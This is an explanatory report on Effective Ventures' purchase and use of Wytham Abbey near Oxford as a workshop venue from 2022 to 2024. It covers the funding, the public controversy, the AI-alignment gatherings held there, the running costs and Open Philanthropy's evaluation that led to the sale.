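# Wytham Abbey as a workshop venue under Effective Ventures, 2022–2024

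## Why Effective Ventures bought a manor house for workshops

Wytham Abbey is a manor house in the village of Wytham, three miles west of Oxford. It has 27 bedrooms and 18 bathrooms and stands in about 23 acres of gardens, woodland and parkland. Effective Ventures, a British charity, bought the house in April 2022 for £14.9 million. Nearly all the money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Effective Ventures ran the house as a residential venue for workshops, retreats and conferences until the end of April 2024, and completed its sale in November 2025.

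The building took its present shape between about 1500 and 1830, according to Savills, the estate agent that later marketed it. It has a gatehouse and battlements, and is listed Grade I, the strictest protection for a historic building in English law. It has been called an "Abbey" only since the early nineteenth century, when the Earl of Abingdon had the principal rooms rebuilt on a larger scale. More recently, the house had contained apartments. In July 2023, fifteen months after the purchase, Effective Ventures obtained planning permission to use it as a conference facility. The charity bought less than 1 per cent of the surrounding 2,500-acre estate, though some people online believed in 2022 that it had bought the whole estate.

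### The charity, the funder and the grants

Effective Ventures was a fiscal sponsor, a charity that holds the money and employs the staff of projects that are not separate legal entities. Most of its projects belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. They included 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income. Until August 2022, Effective Ventures was called the Centre for Effective Altruism, a name it shared with one of its projects. That project, which ran the movement's conferences and online forum, had no part in the decision to buy the manor house, but the shared name led many people to think it was the buyer.

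The foundation Good Ventures, which was Open Philanthropy's main funder (Alexander Berger, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, 2025), made two grants to cover the abbey's purchase, renovation and operation. The latest version of the grant page, published by Good Ventures and dated October 2024, gives the total as £17,324,697. An earlier version, which Open Philanthropy updated in June 2023, gave £17,300,000. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022) lists the abbey as an asset of £14,976,340, so the grants left about £2.3 million for repairs and running costs. Owen Cotton-Barratt, the researcher who proposed the project and raised the money, and his wife also committed to cover a small part of the costs to show that they were willing to share the risk.

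Effective Ventures said in late 2022 that none of the money for the abbey came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had just gone bankrupt, or from people and organisations linked to it. The charity's accounts are consistent with that statement. In the year of the purchase, it received £1,478,708 from the FTX Foundation, less than a tenth of the abbey's price, and separately recorded £17 million of income restricted to the abbey. One of the charity's trustees was also the FTX Foundation's chief executive. The charity later agreed to repay £3,340,021 of FTX money, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023).

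Cotton-Barratt described the charity's part as two decisions. The board first agreed to sponsor the project and accept money earmarked for it. It then bought the house to meet its obligation to the donor. When it signed for the house, the charity therefore could not have chosen to spend the £15 million on something better, contrary to a common complaint. This defence covers only the purchase. Once the sale had gone through, Effective Ventures treated the donor's wishes as met and moved the building's value into its unrestricted funds, so the trustees could then reconsider whether to keep the house.

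Cotton-Barratt was one of those trustees, as was Claire Zabel, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy and ran its programme for enlarging the community of people working on long-term risks. Some critics were astonished that anyone could assess a grant of more than £10 million to a charity on whose board they sat. Others answered that large funders take board seats to watch over their money, and that Zabel gained nothing personally. That seems a fair reply to any suspicion of self-dealing, but it does less to address the worry about her judgement, because she sat on the same board as the person proposing the plan.

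### What the venue was supposed to achieve

Cotton-Barratt and Zabel each explained their reasons in public comments in December 2022, eight months after the purchase. They made five claims in favor of the venue, and testing them requires different kinds of evidence.

Cotton-Barratt took the idea from specialist research centres, where the hosts provide beds, meals and rooms, and visiting experts bring the programme. As a doctoral student he had attended workshops at Oberwolfach, a mathematics institute funded by the German government, and he thought they were probably the best he went to. He later took part in a very productive workshop on the ethics of measuring the global burden of disease at the Brocher Foundation in Switzerland. The charity also named the Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center in Italy as a model. Cotton-Barratt believed that people made more intellectual progress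 when they lived together for a few days and explored new ideas instead of showing off finished results. He wanted to offer this to people asking what it is most important to do in the world.

His evidence was his own experience and that of researchers he had talked to. It is decent evidence that such centres can work, but it comes from fields with plenty of people to fill them. One organiser who supported the purchase put the number of people working to reduce existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) at under a thousand in late 2021. It was unclear whether so small a field could produce enough good workshops to occupy a 27-bedroom house all year.

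The claim about cost and labour came mostly from Zabel. Open Philanthropy supported projects that together ran dozens of events a year, and the number was growing fast. Hiring a venue often cost $30,000 to $100,000, or around $10,000 for a short student event. Suitable places booked up far in advance. Some had faults that nobody discovered until guests arrived, and a few organisers had to move an event halfway through. Organisers also had to learn the layout of each new building, find new suppliers and carry equipment in and out. Zabel's team valued organisers' time highly, so it counted saved labour as a benefit even where no money was saved.

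Cotton-Barratt expected the abbey to be somewhere between "moderately money-saving" and "mildly money-spending" compared with renting space for events that would happen anyway. He did not give the calculation behind this range, and said it depended on assumptions that nobody could check before trying, such as how heavily people would use the house.

Whether the house saved money compared with renting depended heavily on how often it was used. If the £14.9 million could have earned 5 per cent a year elsewhere, the opportunity cost of the capital was £745,000 a year, or about £37,000 per gathering with 20 gatherings a year and £19,000 with 40. Zabel's usual range for a rented venue was about £22,000 to £75,000 at the exchange rate of the grants. The house looks cheap beside all but the least expensive rentals with 40 gatherings a year, but loses much of that advantage with 20. These rough figures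 exclude repairs and the wages of permanent staff.

Cotton-Barratt's main argument was that the abbey could lead to many valuable workshops that would otherwise not happen. An organiser who had a good idea but no time to find a venue might go ahead if a staffed house were available. As evidence that such events were worthwhile, Zabel cited Open Philanthropy's survey of about 200 people involved or interested in longtermist work, which aims to improve the far future. Many reported that in-person events had strongly influenced them. Meetings between newcomers and experienced full-time workers seemed to matter most.

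The survey suggests that good events change careers, although it reached people who had stayed interested and so probably missed many who were unimpressed by an event. It does not show that a shortage of venues was limiting events. If organisers instead lacked ideas, speakers or time, a new building would mostly have hosted events that would have happened elsewhere.

Better conversation is the hardest of the claimed benefits to measure, and both defenders and sceptics of the purchase had only anecdotes about it. Cotton-Barratt attributed it to the immersive setting and to practical features such as several large common rooms. Other defenders argued that a beautiful old building attracts busy people and leads them to take ideas more seriously. Sceptics replied that people can justify any luxury by claiming benefits that can't be measured, and that a grand house might just as easily make its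 guests feel self-important.

Finally, the charity would still own a building that it could sell. For this reason, Cotton-Barratt called the project a much less expensive experiment than it looked, and Zabel's team modelled the real financial stake as in the low millions of pounds or dollars. They accepted that the investment might lose money but thought it unlikely to lose most of its value. This argument depends on the resale price. Country houses of this size have few buyers, and a charity that puts £15 million into one concentrates its risk in a single asset. The charity also forgoes the return it could have earned on the purchase price, which at 5 per cent a year passes £2 million within three years, even if the house later sells for what it cost.

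These claims reflected two somewhat different purposes. Cotton-Barratt wanted open-minded intellectual work and preferred to keep the focus on questions. Zabel's team judged a grant by how many promising people per dollar it would lead into careers in the team's priority areas. Cotton-Barratt could therefore consider a quiet week among senior researchers very successful even if it added little by the team's measure.

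### Why this house

The organisers wanted to be near Oxford because many of the people they hoped to bring together already worked there. Buying further out would have saved little money unless they accepted a much longer journey from Oxford and London. They searched online for properties with at least 20 bedrooms within about 50 minutes of Oxford, and visited the three they found for sale. All three were country houses, which often become events venues in England.

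The other two properties were much cheaper, at roughly £6 million and £9 million. Both needed work that would have cost millions and probably taken years, and a later buyer might not have paid extra for the improvements. Each had about 20,000 square feet and only one large room, which held perhaps 40 people, so guests would have had to eat and work in the same space. Wytham had about 27,000 square feet and several rooms that could hold more than 40.

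This is a reasonable case for choosing Wytham, given the decision to buy a large house near Oxford, but it doesn't settle whether the search should have been so narrow. Critics suggested plainer buildings, or cheaper towns with a good train service, and Cotton-Barratt's account of the search includes no cost comparison with either. Zabel answered that busy professionals are harder to attract to distant places and that travel takes up staff and speakers' time.

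### The agreement on a sale

Open Philanthropy had doubts from the start. Zabel listed four:

- Cotton-Barratt was driving the project but did not want to be the main person overseeing the house and its events.
- Repairs and upkeep might take far more time and money than he forecast.
- The purchase might be moving too fast, before anyone had properly investigated the property or waited for a better one.
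- Nobody had pinned down how many events there would be, of what kind, and whether the house would suit enough of them.

Open Philanthropy went ahead partly because it was experimenting with saying yes by default to projects that were ready to start and served its main aims. It also had the protection of an understanding about selling the venue. According to Zabel, Open Philanthropy told Cotton-Barratt that it would check how much the venue was used, estimate the value of that use, and discuss a sale if things were going badly. Berger, who was co-chief executive when the foundation made the grant, described a firmer agreement in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024). He wrote, in a passage that a reader quoted beneath the *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey*, that the two organisations had agreed in advance that Open Philanthropy would ask for a sale if the venue proved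 not cost-effective enough, all things considered.

Effective Ventures would keep the proceeds and, according to the grant page, use them for its running costs. Zabel expected them to replace some grants from Open Philanthropy and others, so the foundation could indirectly recover part of its money. None of these accounts gives a number of events, a cost per event or a date that would trigger the request. The test was whether the venue was a better use of the money than the alternatives, so the result could change even if nothing changed at the abbey.

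When Open Philanthropy committed the money in November 2021, and still when the sale went through the following April, FTX was promising enormous sums for work on global catastrophic risks. Funders expected plenty of money, so they lowered their funding bar, the least good per pound that they would accept. After FTX collapsed in November 2022 and the promised money vanished, funders raised the bar. By that December, Zabel did not know whether Open Philanthropy would make the same grant again.

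### The "castle"

The purchase became a public controversy in the same month. *The New Yorker* had mentioned it in August, but many people in the movement learned of it from hostile social media posts, weeks after FTX's bankruptcy had damaged effective altruism's reputation. Critics objected that a movement known for asking how many lives a donation could save, and for urging people to give accordingly, had bought what they called a castle for a sum that could have paid for millions of mosquito nets. Some members cared less about appearances than about the lack of calculations justifying the price. One remarked that the explanation would have read much the same had the house cost £1.5 million or £150 million. Cotton-Barratt replied that the grant was for this project alone, that the building kept its value, and that he had been a little nervous about how it would look but thought people should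 choose what is good over what looks good. He had planned to announce the venue once it could take public applications. Zabel conceded that Open Philanthropy had considered the risk to its own reputation but given too little thought to everyone else's, and that it had thought of the abbey as a resource for work on existential risk, without seeing how it would look in the hands of a charity then called the Centre for Effective Altruism.

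## The workshops and retreats held at the abbey

The abbey hosted about 57 gatherings in the 25 months that Effective Ventures ran it. Effective Ventures hosted seven groups as a trial from the purchase on 1 April 2022 to the end of June. It ran about 30 workshops and conferences in the financial year ending in June 2023 and planned about 40 for the following year. Only about 20 took place, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024*.

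The closure in April 2024 explains part of the shortfall. But at a rate of 40 a year, the venue would have hosted about 27 gatherings by the end of February, before the charity decided in March to wind the project down. Unless the team had scheduled an unusually busy spring, the venue was already behind its plan and was probably hosting events at about the same rate as the year before.

These counts are a rough measure of use, because a two-day meeting counts as much as a week-long conference. Thirty gatherings would have occupied the house for a third of the year if they averaged four nights each, and for more than half if they averaged seven.

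A critic of the project found only eleven workshops on its website. Both figures can be right, because the team first made a website during FY23 and still planned to expand it the following year, and some groups met privately. The list is better read as a sample than as a full count, so outsiders can check little about most of the gatherings, including who attended and what they discussed.

Public sources give some detail about four gatherings, one of which only probably took place at the abbey.

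| Gathering | Date | Attendance | Evidence for the venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain emulation workshop | 22–23 May 2023 | 35 guests | Inferred from a description |
| Retreat on AI alignment and active inference | 2023 | Private; number unknown | An organiser's comment |
| Developmental Interpretability Conference | 5–12 November 2023 | Open to applicants; number unknown | The organisers' announcement |
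| Derivatives in Logic and Learning | 13–14 November 2023 | "A small number of people" | The workshop's web page |

### The Developmental Interpretability Conference

The best-documented gathering is a week-long conference on how neural networks acquire their abilities. Its organisers came from Timaeus, a research organisation announced only in late October 2023. Timaeus works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Its staff worked remotely and relied on workshops and conferences to meet in person.

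A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little so that the network makes fewer errors. Nobody designs the final weights, and researchers mostly can't tell how a network works by reading them. Interpretability is the attempt to understand how networks work, and developmental interpretability does this by watching structure form during training, much as a biologist might study an embryo. Timaeus (2023) hoped that this approach would lead to tests that help prevent dangerous abilities or values from developing.

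The approach draws on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics founded by Sumio Watanabe. The theory treats all the possible settings of a network's weights as a landscape, where the height at each point is the network's error. The shape of the low ground matters as well as its height. In some low places, almost any small change to the weights makes the network worse. In others, many nearby settings work about equally well, so the network is effectively simpler than its number of weights suggests. The local learning coefficient measures this effective complexity.

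According to the theory, learning can proceed in jumps. For a Bayesian learner that has seen n examples, each low region of the landscape has a score of roughly nL + λ log n, where L is the average error in the region and λ is its learning coefficient. The learner favours the region with the lowest score. Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.10 and a coefficient of 2, and a complex one has an error of 0.05 and a coefficient of 5. With 100 examples, the simple solution scores about 19 and the complex one about 28, so the learner favours the simple one. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution scores about 114 and the complex one about 85, so the learner favours the complex one. The switch happens at around 350 examples and is called a phase transition.

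Engineers instead train real networks with a method that moves step by step downhill, and when the conference met, it was unclear whether the predictions would carry over. A reader of the Timaeus announcement asked whether anyone had established such transitions outside toy models. A researcher working on the agenda replied that they had not yet, but there was reason to be fairly confident.

The conference taught the basics of the theory and presented recent work. It followed a larger introduction to the subject in Berkeley that summer, but newcomers and people who doubted that AI threatened humanity could also apply. When places ran out, the organisers offered online access to some talks and said people might be able to visit for a day. Attendance was free. The abbey provided beds, food and transport from Oxford, but participants generally had to pay for their own travel to the city.

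Timaeus (2024) reported that the event brought in academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan, which was close to what the abbey's funder wanted. Timaeus believed that AI safety lacked senior researchers and mentors, and hoped to persuade established scientists to spend time on it. But it did not report how many of the visitors went on to work on AI safety. Three months after the conference, it still described a shortage of senior researchers as a bottleneck in its own work.

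By then, Timaeus and its collaborators could estimate the learning coefficient accurately in simplified networks with up to 100 million weights. They had also found distinct stages of development in two small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, the larger of which had 3 million weights. Because these stages were not always sudden when measured in training steps, the researchers began calling them "developmental stages" instead of phase transitions. They expected that not all important structure would form in stages, but that enough would to make the approach worthwhile.

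The four papers Timaeus listed in its report should not be credited to the abbey. Two were mostly or entirely finished before the organisation launched in October. The other two appeared after the conference, but Timaeus did not trace either to a conversation there and classed the conference as outreach.

The event belonged to a line of work that continued. About a year later, in Daniel Filan's interview *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland, the executive director of Timaeus, called organising events a key part of its outreach. By then, another conference, ILIAD, had brought the same theory together with several other mathematical approaches to AI safety. Hoogland's team had also used a refined version of the learning coefficient to find a new mechanism in small language models, which seems to help them close nested brackets and quotation marks in the right order. The conference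 therefore looks like a useful early meeting of a research community that lasted, though the community might have grown much the same way without it.

There is also some doubt about whether the net effect was good. Timaeus acknowledged that progress in its field, and its efforts to attract more scientists, could speed up AI development as well as make AI safer. It argued that scientists would become interested in alignment anyway as the risks grew more visible, and that it could help them contribute responsibly.

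### The two days that followed

The day after the conference ended, a smaller workshop began at the abbey on what the derivative of an algorithm is, a question that spans logic and machine learning. In calculus, a derivative measures how much a result changes when its input changes slightly. Training a neural network relies on derivatives to determine which way to adjust each weight. An ordinary algorithm runs in separate steps, so it is much less obvious what a slight change to it would be. The organisers also wanted to discuss whether the way an algorithm is learned reflects its structure.

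Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a member of Timaeus's core team, and William Troiani, a mathematician at the universities of Melbourne and Paris 13, described *Derivatives in Logic and Learning* (2023) on its page as a long brainstorming session with a few informal talks, where participants could raise their own questions. The abbey provided food and beds, but there was no money for travel.

This format is closest to what Cotton-Barratt had in mind when he proposed the venue. There is no known record of what the participants concluded, which is unsurprising for an event of this kind but makes its value very hard to judge.

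Timaeus wrote that, after its conference, a two-day programme introduced senior researchers to long-term open problems in one part of its research agenda. The length, timing and shared organiser suggest that this was the same workshop, although Timaeus did not name it. If so, the venue made it easy to add a second event for people who had already travelled to Oxford. It is unclear whether Effective Ventures counted the nine days as one gathering or two.

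### The retreat on active inference

The Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) held a private research retreat at the abbey in 2023. ACS wanted to create more contact between people working on AI alignment and people working on active inference. An organiser mentioned the retreat in a comment on Effective Ventures' announcement that the venue would close.

Active inference is a theory of how living things, and perhaps machines, perceive and act. It assumes that an agent constantly predicts what it will sense. When a prediction fails, the agent can revise its picture of the world, which is perception, or change the world to fit the prediction, which is action. Someone who expects to be warm but feels cold might conclude that the heating is off and then turn it on. The theory describes both responses as ways of reducing the same mathematical quantity, a measure of how badly the agent's model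 fits what it senses.

The theory may be useful for alignment because of how it handles goals. Many AI researchers describe an agent as having beliefs about the world and, separately, a reward that it tries to maximise. In active inference, a goal is a kind of prediction that the agent acts to fulfil. This gives researchers another way to ask what a system's goals are and where the boundary between it and its surroundings lies. People disagree about whether it answers those questions any better.

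The organiser wrote that the retreat had attracted some of the best people from both fields and had been "pretty valuable" for the kind of alignment research the organiser cared about. This is one of the few public assessments of a particular gathering by someone who was there, but it named no participants, papers or later collaborations. The organiser also acknowledged reasons to be biased: Open Philanthropy funded an organisation the organiser led, and the organiser had friends on all sides of the decision to close the abbey.

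### The whole brain emulation workshop

The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that supports research on emerging technologies, held a workshop on whole brain emulation in Oxfordshire on 22 and 23 May 2023. Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it as software. Participants split into working groups, and there were prizes of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

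The event's planner wrote in *Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* that thirty-five guests came from around the world and spent three days in "a beautiful English abbey" in Oxford. The extra day may include arrivals or departures. The venue was probably Wytham Abbey, which was then hosting residential workshops for people with similar interests. But Oxfordshire has other old houses called abbeys, and neither the planner nor Foresight named this one.

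According to the planner's summary, the subject had become more urgent because by 2023 many people expected AI to match human abilities sooner than they had before. Earlier estimates of when this might happen had varied widely, and most discussions had assumed that brain emulation was a long way off. Some now looked at emulation again. Some people think that software copied from human brains would share human values more reliably than an AI built from scratch. Earlier discussions had not resolved an old objection that the neuroscience needed to copy a brain might help engineers build more capable AI without making it any safer.

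Foresight held its 2024 workshop on the subject at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, California. The series could therefore continue without the abbey, although moving to California would have changed who could easily attend.

### Who used the house

Three gatherings certainly took place at the abbey, and a fourth probably did. All four were meetings of researchers, which does not fit the image of the house as a retreat for billionaires. No wealthy guests appear in the accounts of these meetings, and participants at the best-documented one had to pay for their own travel to Oxford.

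Four gatherings out of about 57 are too few to rule out other uses. Until February 2024, Effective Ventures housed Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and brings them together with experts at private events. Longview held a multi-day event in the first half of 2022, around the time the abbey opened, but Effective Ventures did not say where. A donor meeting at the abbey would have been normal for a charity of this kind, and quite different from lending the house to rich people for their own enjoyment. These records contain no evidence of such lending.

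The four also poorly represent the range of subjects. All concerned AI alignment or related ideas, and none was mainly about preventing pandemics, governing AI, or global priorities research, which studies where resources can do the most good. Yet Effective Ventures housed the Centre for the Governance of AI, which organised workshops, and Forethought, which supported global priorities research. Both had reason to use the abbey. AI alignment researchers often announce and discuss their events on public forums, so these are probably overrepresented in the public record.

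### Whether the gatherings needed the abbey

None of the organisers wrote that their event would have been impossible elsewhere. The ACS organiser came closest, saying that the Oxford location had been "very useful", a remark about the city as much as the house, and that such events would be harder to run after the closure. The organiser also liked the building, which felt more like an old Oxford college than the large conference hall the movement had recently used in California.

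Money may have mattered more to Timaeus than atmosphere. Its funding at launch was a $142,000 grant, and renting a venue at the prices Open Philanthropy described, $30,000 to $100,000, would have used between a fifth and 70 per cent of that. Timaeus would have struggled to pay for a free, week-long residential conference by itself, but it could perhaps have found a sponsor or held a shorter event at a university. In September 2023, members of the same team had run a four-day workshop with collaborators at the University of Amsterdam, and the next month they helped to organise a two-day hackathon in Melbourne. Without the abbey, the conference might well still have happened, but been shorter and less sociable.

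The Open Philanthropy employee who assessed the venue before it closed wrote beneath Effective Ventures' announcement that some events would not have taken place without the abbey. Some organisers could not have obtained money for a venue in time, and others lacked the staff to find a building and arrange the food. The employee thought that some of the remaining events would have been held anyway, but for less time or without overnight stays, and did not publish a list or a number for either group.

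## Who ran the venue and what it cost

The Wytham project had its own director, staff and budget within Effective Ventures. The project's director reported to the charity's chief executive, who reported to the trustees.

Effective Ventures had a senior management team in FY22, but its accounts list no chief executive before November 2022, more than seven months after it bought Wytham Abbey. It did not adopt a formal scheme for delegating the board's powers to the chief executive and project leads until early 2023. The limits of the abbey director's authority were therefore less formal for most of the venue's first year.

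All six trustees at the time of the purchase had left the board by the end of March 2024. Cotton-Barratt resigned in February 2023, and Zabel resigned in the month the charity decided to close the venue. At most two of the six could have taken part in that decision.

### Staff and services

Cotton-Barratt had not wanted to be in charge of the house. Effective Ventures appointed a managing director and hired a property manager within three months of the purchase. In FY23 it added a project manager, a house manager, a chef and an event operations worker. It is unclear whether six people ever held these roles at the same time.

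The charity did not publish what the team earned. Its average employee cost about £95,000 in FY23, including pension contributions and national insurance, so six average employees would have cost about £570,000 a year. A team with a chef and a house manager may well have cost less, but wages were probably among the largest expenses.

The staff did much of the work for organisers that Zabel had described, such as arranging beds and meals. There is no public record of a hire charge, but Effective Ventures' accounts show that two of its other projects contributed to the running of the building in FY24. Longview gave £7,000 and the Centre for the Governance of AI gave £6,500. These payments suggest that both projects used the house, although the charity did not link the money to particular events. If the payments were fees, they were token ones, since together they covered little more than 1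 per cent of that year's running costs.

It is also unclear how the team chose between proposals. The charity described the project's purpose as running educational conferences related to its mission and giving researchers a place to work together on problems of global significance. Almost any group in the movement could have claimed to fit that description. A network of advisers, which the team planned to expand in FY24, may have helped to select events. The charity's accounts don't give selection criteria or say how many groups it turned away. If it had turned away many good proposals, that would have been evidence that a shortage of venues was holding events back.

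### Repairs and planning permission

During FY23 the team repaired the electrical, heating, fire safety and drainage systems. Two larger jobs remained: the roof needed repairs, and Effective Ventures wanted to improve the heating. It planned to look into conservation grants that might pay for the roof repairs and the upkeep of other historic parts of the building. Its next annual report mentions neither job, so it is unclear how much of this work the team did before the venue closed.

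The charity never published the cost of the abbey's repairs, but its accounts show spending on repairs and maintenance within support costs, which covered other buildings too. This spending rose from about £114,000 in FY22 to £655,705 in FY23, when the team was repairing the abbey's main systems, then fell to £281,696 in FY24. If most of the FY23 increase of roughly £540,000 was for the abbey, those repairs took almost a quarter of the £2.3 million left from the grants after the purchase.

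A charity can record a major improvement as part of an asset and spread its cost over many years. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* implies that only about £70,000 of later work at the abbey was treated this way, so nearly all the repairs must be part of the yearly spending.

The abbey also used a lot of energy. The charity's four properties (the abbey, two offices and a house for visitors) used 855,000 kilowatt-hours in FY24 and 505,000 in FY25, when the abbey stood empty. The difference is roughly what 25 British homes use in a year. Some of the fall must have other causes, since the charity also sold the visitors' house and lost many of its staff as projects became independent.

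Planning application P23/V0312/FUL was for using the house partly as a residential conference centre. About 37 of the roughly 57 gatherings had taken place by the time permission was granted in July 2023. English planning law requires permission only when the use of a building changes materially, so the earlier gatherings did not necessarily break any rules. But the plan for 40 gatherings a year would have been hard to sustain without permission.

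### The Wytham fund

Effective Ventures kept the abbey's money in two funds. The restricted fund held donations that the charity could spend only on the project. The designated fund held the value of the building, which the trustees had set aside for the abbey but could use for something else.

The table adds the two funds together because neither makes much sense by itself. In FY23 the charity charged all of the abbey's spending to the designated fund and left the restricted fund untouched at £1,650,637. In FY24 it recorded income of £1,393,113 in the designated fund and negative income of £716,887 in the restricted fund. The FY24 entries look mostly like a correction of the previous year's bookkeeping.

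| Thousands of pounds | FY22 (3 months) | FY23 | FY24 | FY25 (closed) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Income | 17,000 | 520 | 676 | 255 |
| Running costs and repairs | 373 | about 1,844 | 964 | about 187 |
| Depreciation | 0 | about 150 | 151 | about 151 |
| Write-down of the building | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8,594 |
| Transfers from other funds | 0 | 0 | 31 | 5 |
| Balance at year end, including the building | 16,627 | 15,154 | 14,745 | 6,074 |

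Depreciation spreads the building's price over its expected life, which the charity took to be 100 years. It reduces the building's value in the accounts but involves no payment. The charity gave only total spending for FY23 and FY25, so the table's split between depreciation and other spending is an estimate for those years. It should be close, because depreciation came to £452,656 over three years, or about £151,000 a year. The FY24 figure is also an inference, based on the designated fund's only spending that year, £151,062, which is almost exactly a year's depreciation.

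From the purchase to June 2024, the project spent about £3.2 million on running costs and repairs, some £800,000 more than the grants had left for them. By June 2023, after fifteen months, the two funds held only about £300,000 beyond the value of the building, and a year later they held almost nothing beyond it. Zabel had worried that upkeep might cost far more than Cotton-Barratt forecast. These figures suggest that she was right to worry, but the size of his error can't be calculated without his forecast.

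The venue stayed open in FY24 only because it received more money. Its recorded income up to June 2024 was about £18.2 million, nearly £900,000 more than the two published grants. The charity did not itemise the difference. Some of it may have come from the contribution that Cotton-Barratt and his wife had promised, from users of the house or from elsewhere in the charity.

In FY25, Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) seems to have paid for the empty abbey mostly from its general funds. One note in its accounts lists £255,454 of income for the abbey, but another lists only £1,109 of income and records almost the same amount as the first note's figure as a transfer from general funds. Excluding depreciation and the write-down, spending on the abbey was about £187,000, or £3,600 a week.

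The table may understate what the venue cost to run. The charity explained in its FY25 accounts that it charged restricted funds for central services and recorded the charges as a reduction in those funds' income instead of as spending. If it did the same in FY24, the abbey's share of the charity's central costs is included in that year's negative income instead of its spending.

The accounts also give no separate figures for the abbey's wages, food, energy, insurance or cleaning, and no estimate for the roof. Outsiders could not see a full year's spending while the venue was operating normally, because the auditor did not sign the FY23 accounts until 12 March 2024, the month the charity decided to close the project.

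### The cost of a gathering

A commenter on the movement's online forum suggested, as a rule of thumb, that owning a property costs about 5 per cent of its value each year. For the abbey this is £745,000, the same as the earlier estimate of the opportunity cost of the capital. The commenter also guessed that housing 25 people in Oxford for four nights would cost $20,000, or about £15,000. At that price, the abbey would have needed to host about 50 such gatherings a year to justify the cost of owning it.

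The rule of thumb leaves out the chef, the event staff and the food, but most of these costs can be estimated from the accounts. In FY24, running costs and repairs came to about £48,000 for each of the 20 or so gatherings. In FY23, they came to about £61,000 for each of 30 gatherings, or about £43,000 without the £540,000 that may have been spent on that year's large repairs. Ordinary running costs were therefore probably between £40,000 and £50,000 per gathering, excluding the cost of having money tied up in the building.

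The next table combines the rule of thumb with FY24 spending, assuming spending would have stayed the same however many groups came.

| Gatherings a year | Owning the house, at 5% | Running it, at FY24 spending | Total per gathering |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | £37,000 | £48,000 | £85,000 |
| 30 | £25,000 | £32,000 | £57,000 |
| 40 | £19,000 | £24,000 | £43,000 |

The lower rows understate the venue's costs, because more guests eat more food and need more staff. But rules of thumb like the commenter's often include some upkeep, in which case the table counts it twice and overstates costs. Neither error is likely to change the overall picture. Doubling the number of gatherings would have cut the cost of each one by nearly half.

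On these assumptions, the abbey would have needed about 23 gatherings a year to match the cost per gathering of the most expensive rentals in Zabel's usual range, about £75,000. To match the cheapest, about £22,000, it would have needed about 78 a year, or three every two weeks. A single house with a small staff could hardly have managed that many. With the 40 gatherings the team planned, the cost of each would have been near the middle of the range. With the 20 that took place in FY24, each cost more than the most expensive rentals in the range. The comparison is a little unfair to the abbey because rental prices may not include meals or the help of event staff.

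It also treats all gatherings as equal. If a typical gathering in FY24 had 25 guests for four nights, the running costs alone were about £480 per person per night, roughly three times the commenter's guess for a bed in Oxford. If they stayed for a week, the figure falls to about £275. Effective Ventures did not publish the number of guests or how long they stayed, so there is no way to tell which figure is closer.

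## Whether the venue was worth its cost

Effective Ventures decided in March 2024 to close the venue and sell the house. Elizabeth Garrett, the project's managing director, said this was because "we did not meet the funding bar of our major funders" (quoted in Civil Society, *Crypto-backed charity plans closure and £17m Oxford property sale*, 2024).

Open Philanthropy had asked for the sale, as its agreement with the charity allowed. The charity's board could have refused, but it would then have needed another donor to pay for the venue, and it would have been defying the funder that provided £14.4 million of its £31.7 million income that year. Open Philanthropy's evaluation therefore probably determined the decision to sell.

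### Open Philanthropy's evaluation

Max Daniel, who led the evaluation and is now Coefficient Giving's chief of staff, described it in a comment on the charity's announcement. He recommended that Open Philanthropy stop funding the project and that the charity sell the house. He considered the two questions separately because another donor might have paid to keep the venue open.

Daniel counted three benefits. The abbey saved money for events that would otherwise have hired a venue, allowed some events that would not otherwise have happened, and improved others. He then compared what Open Philanthropy would pay for these benefits with the operating costs, excluding the capital tied up in the building. The costs of past events clearly exceeded the benefits at the funding bar that the foundation adopted after November 2022, but he wrote that the benefits would have comfortably exceeded the costs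 at the earlier bar.

Daniel didn't publish his figures, but for the result to flip as he described, much of the venue's value must have come from the events it made possible or improved. When a funder raises its bar, a pound saved on venue hire is still worth a pound, but a good workshop is worth fewer pounds than before because the funder could now do more good with the same money elsewhere. As a hypothetical example, suppose the abbey saved £300,000 a year in hire costs and had other benefits for which the funder would once have paid £1 million. The total of £1.3 million exceeds the venue's FY24 running costs of £964,000. If the bar doubles, the other benefits are worth only £500,000 to the funder, and the total falls to £800,000, which is below the running costs.

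Berger did not say exactly how far Open Philanthropy had raised its bar for funding, but a doubling is a reasonable guess. In Open Philanthropy's review of 2023, he wrote that FTX's collapse had more than halved the money the foundation expected funders to spend on global catastrophic risks. The foundation usually assumes that halving the money in a field doubles the good that the next pound can do.

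The savings are easier to check. Someone who had run events in Oxford estimated from a college's 2020 price list that bedrooms, meals and lecture rooms cost at least £4,500 a day for 30 people, or about £6,000 for 40. If all 20 or so gatherings in FY24 had 40 guests, lasted a week and would otherwise have paid those prices, the abbey would have saved £840,000, still less than it cost to run. If they had 30 guests and lasted four days, it would have saved £360,000. Some venues charge more than colleges, and the savings would have covered the running costs if the average gathering would otherwise have spent £48,000 on a venue, around the middle of Zabel's range. But some gatherings would not have hired a venue at all, so Daniel's conclusion about the past looks right unless the abbey's other benefits were large.

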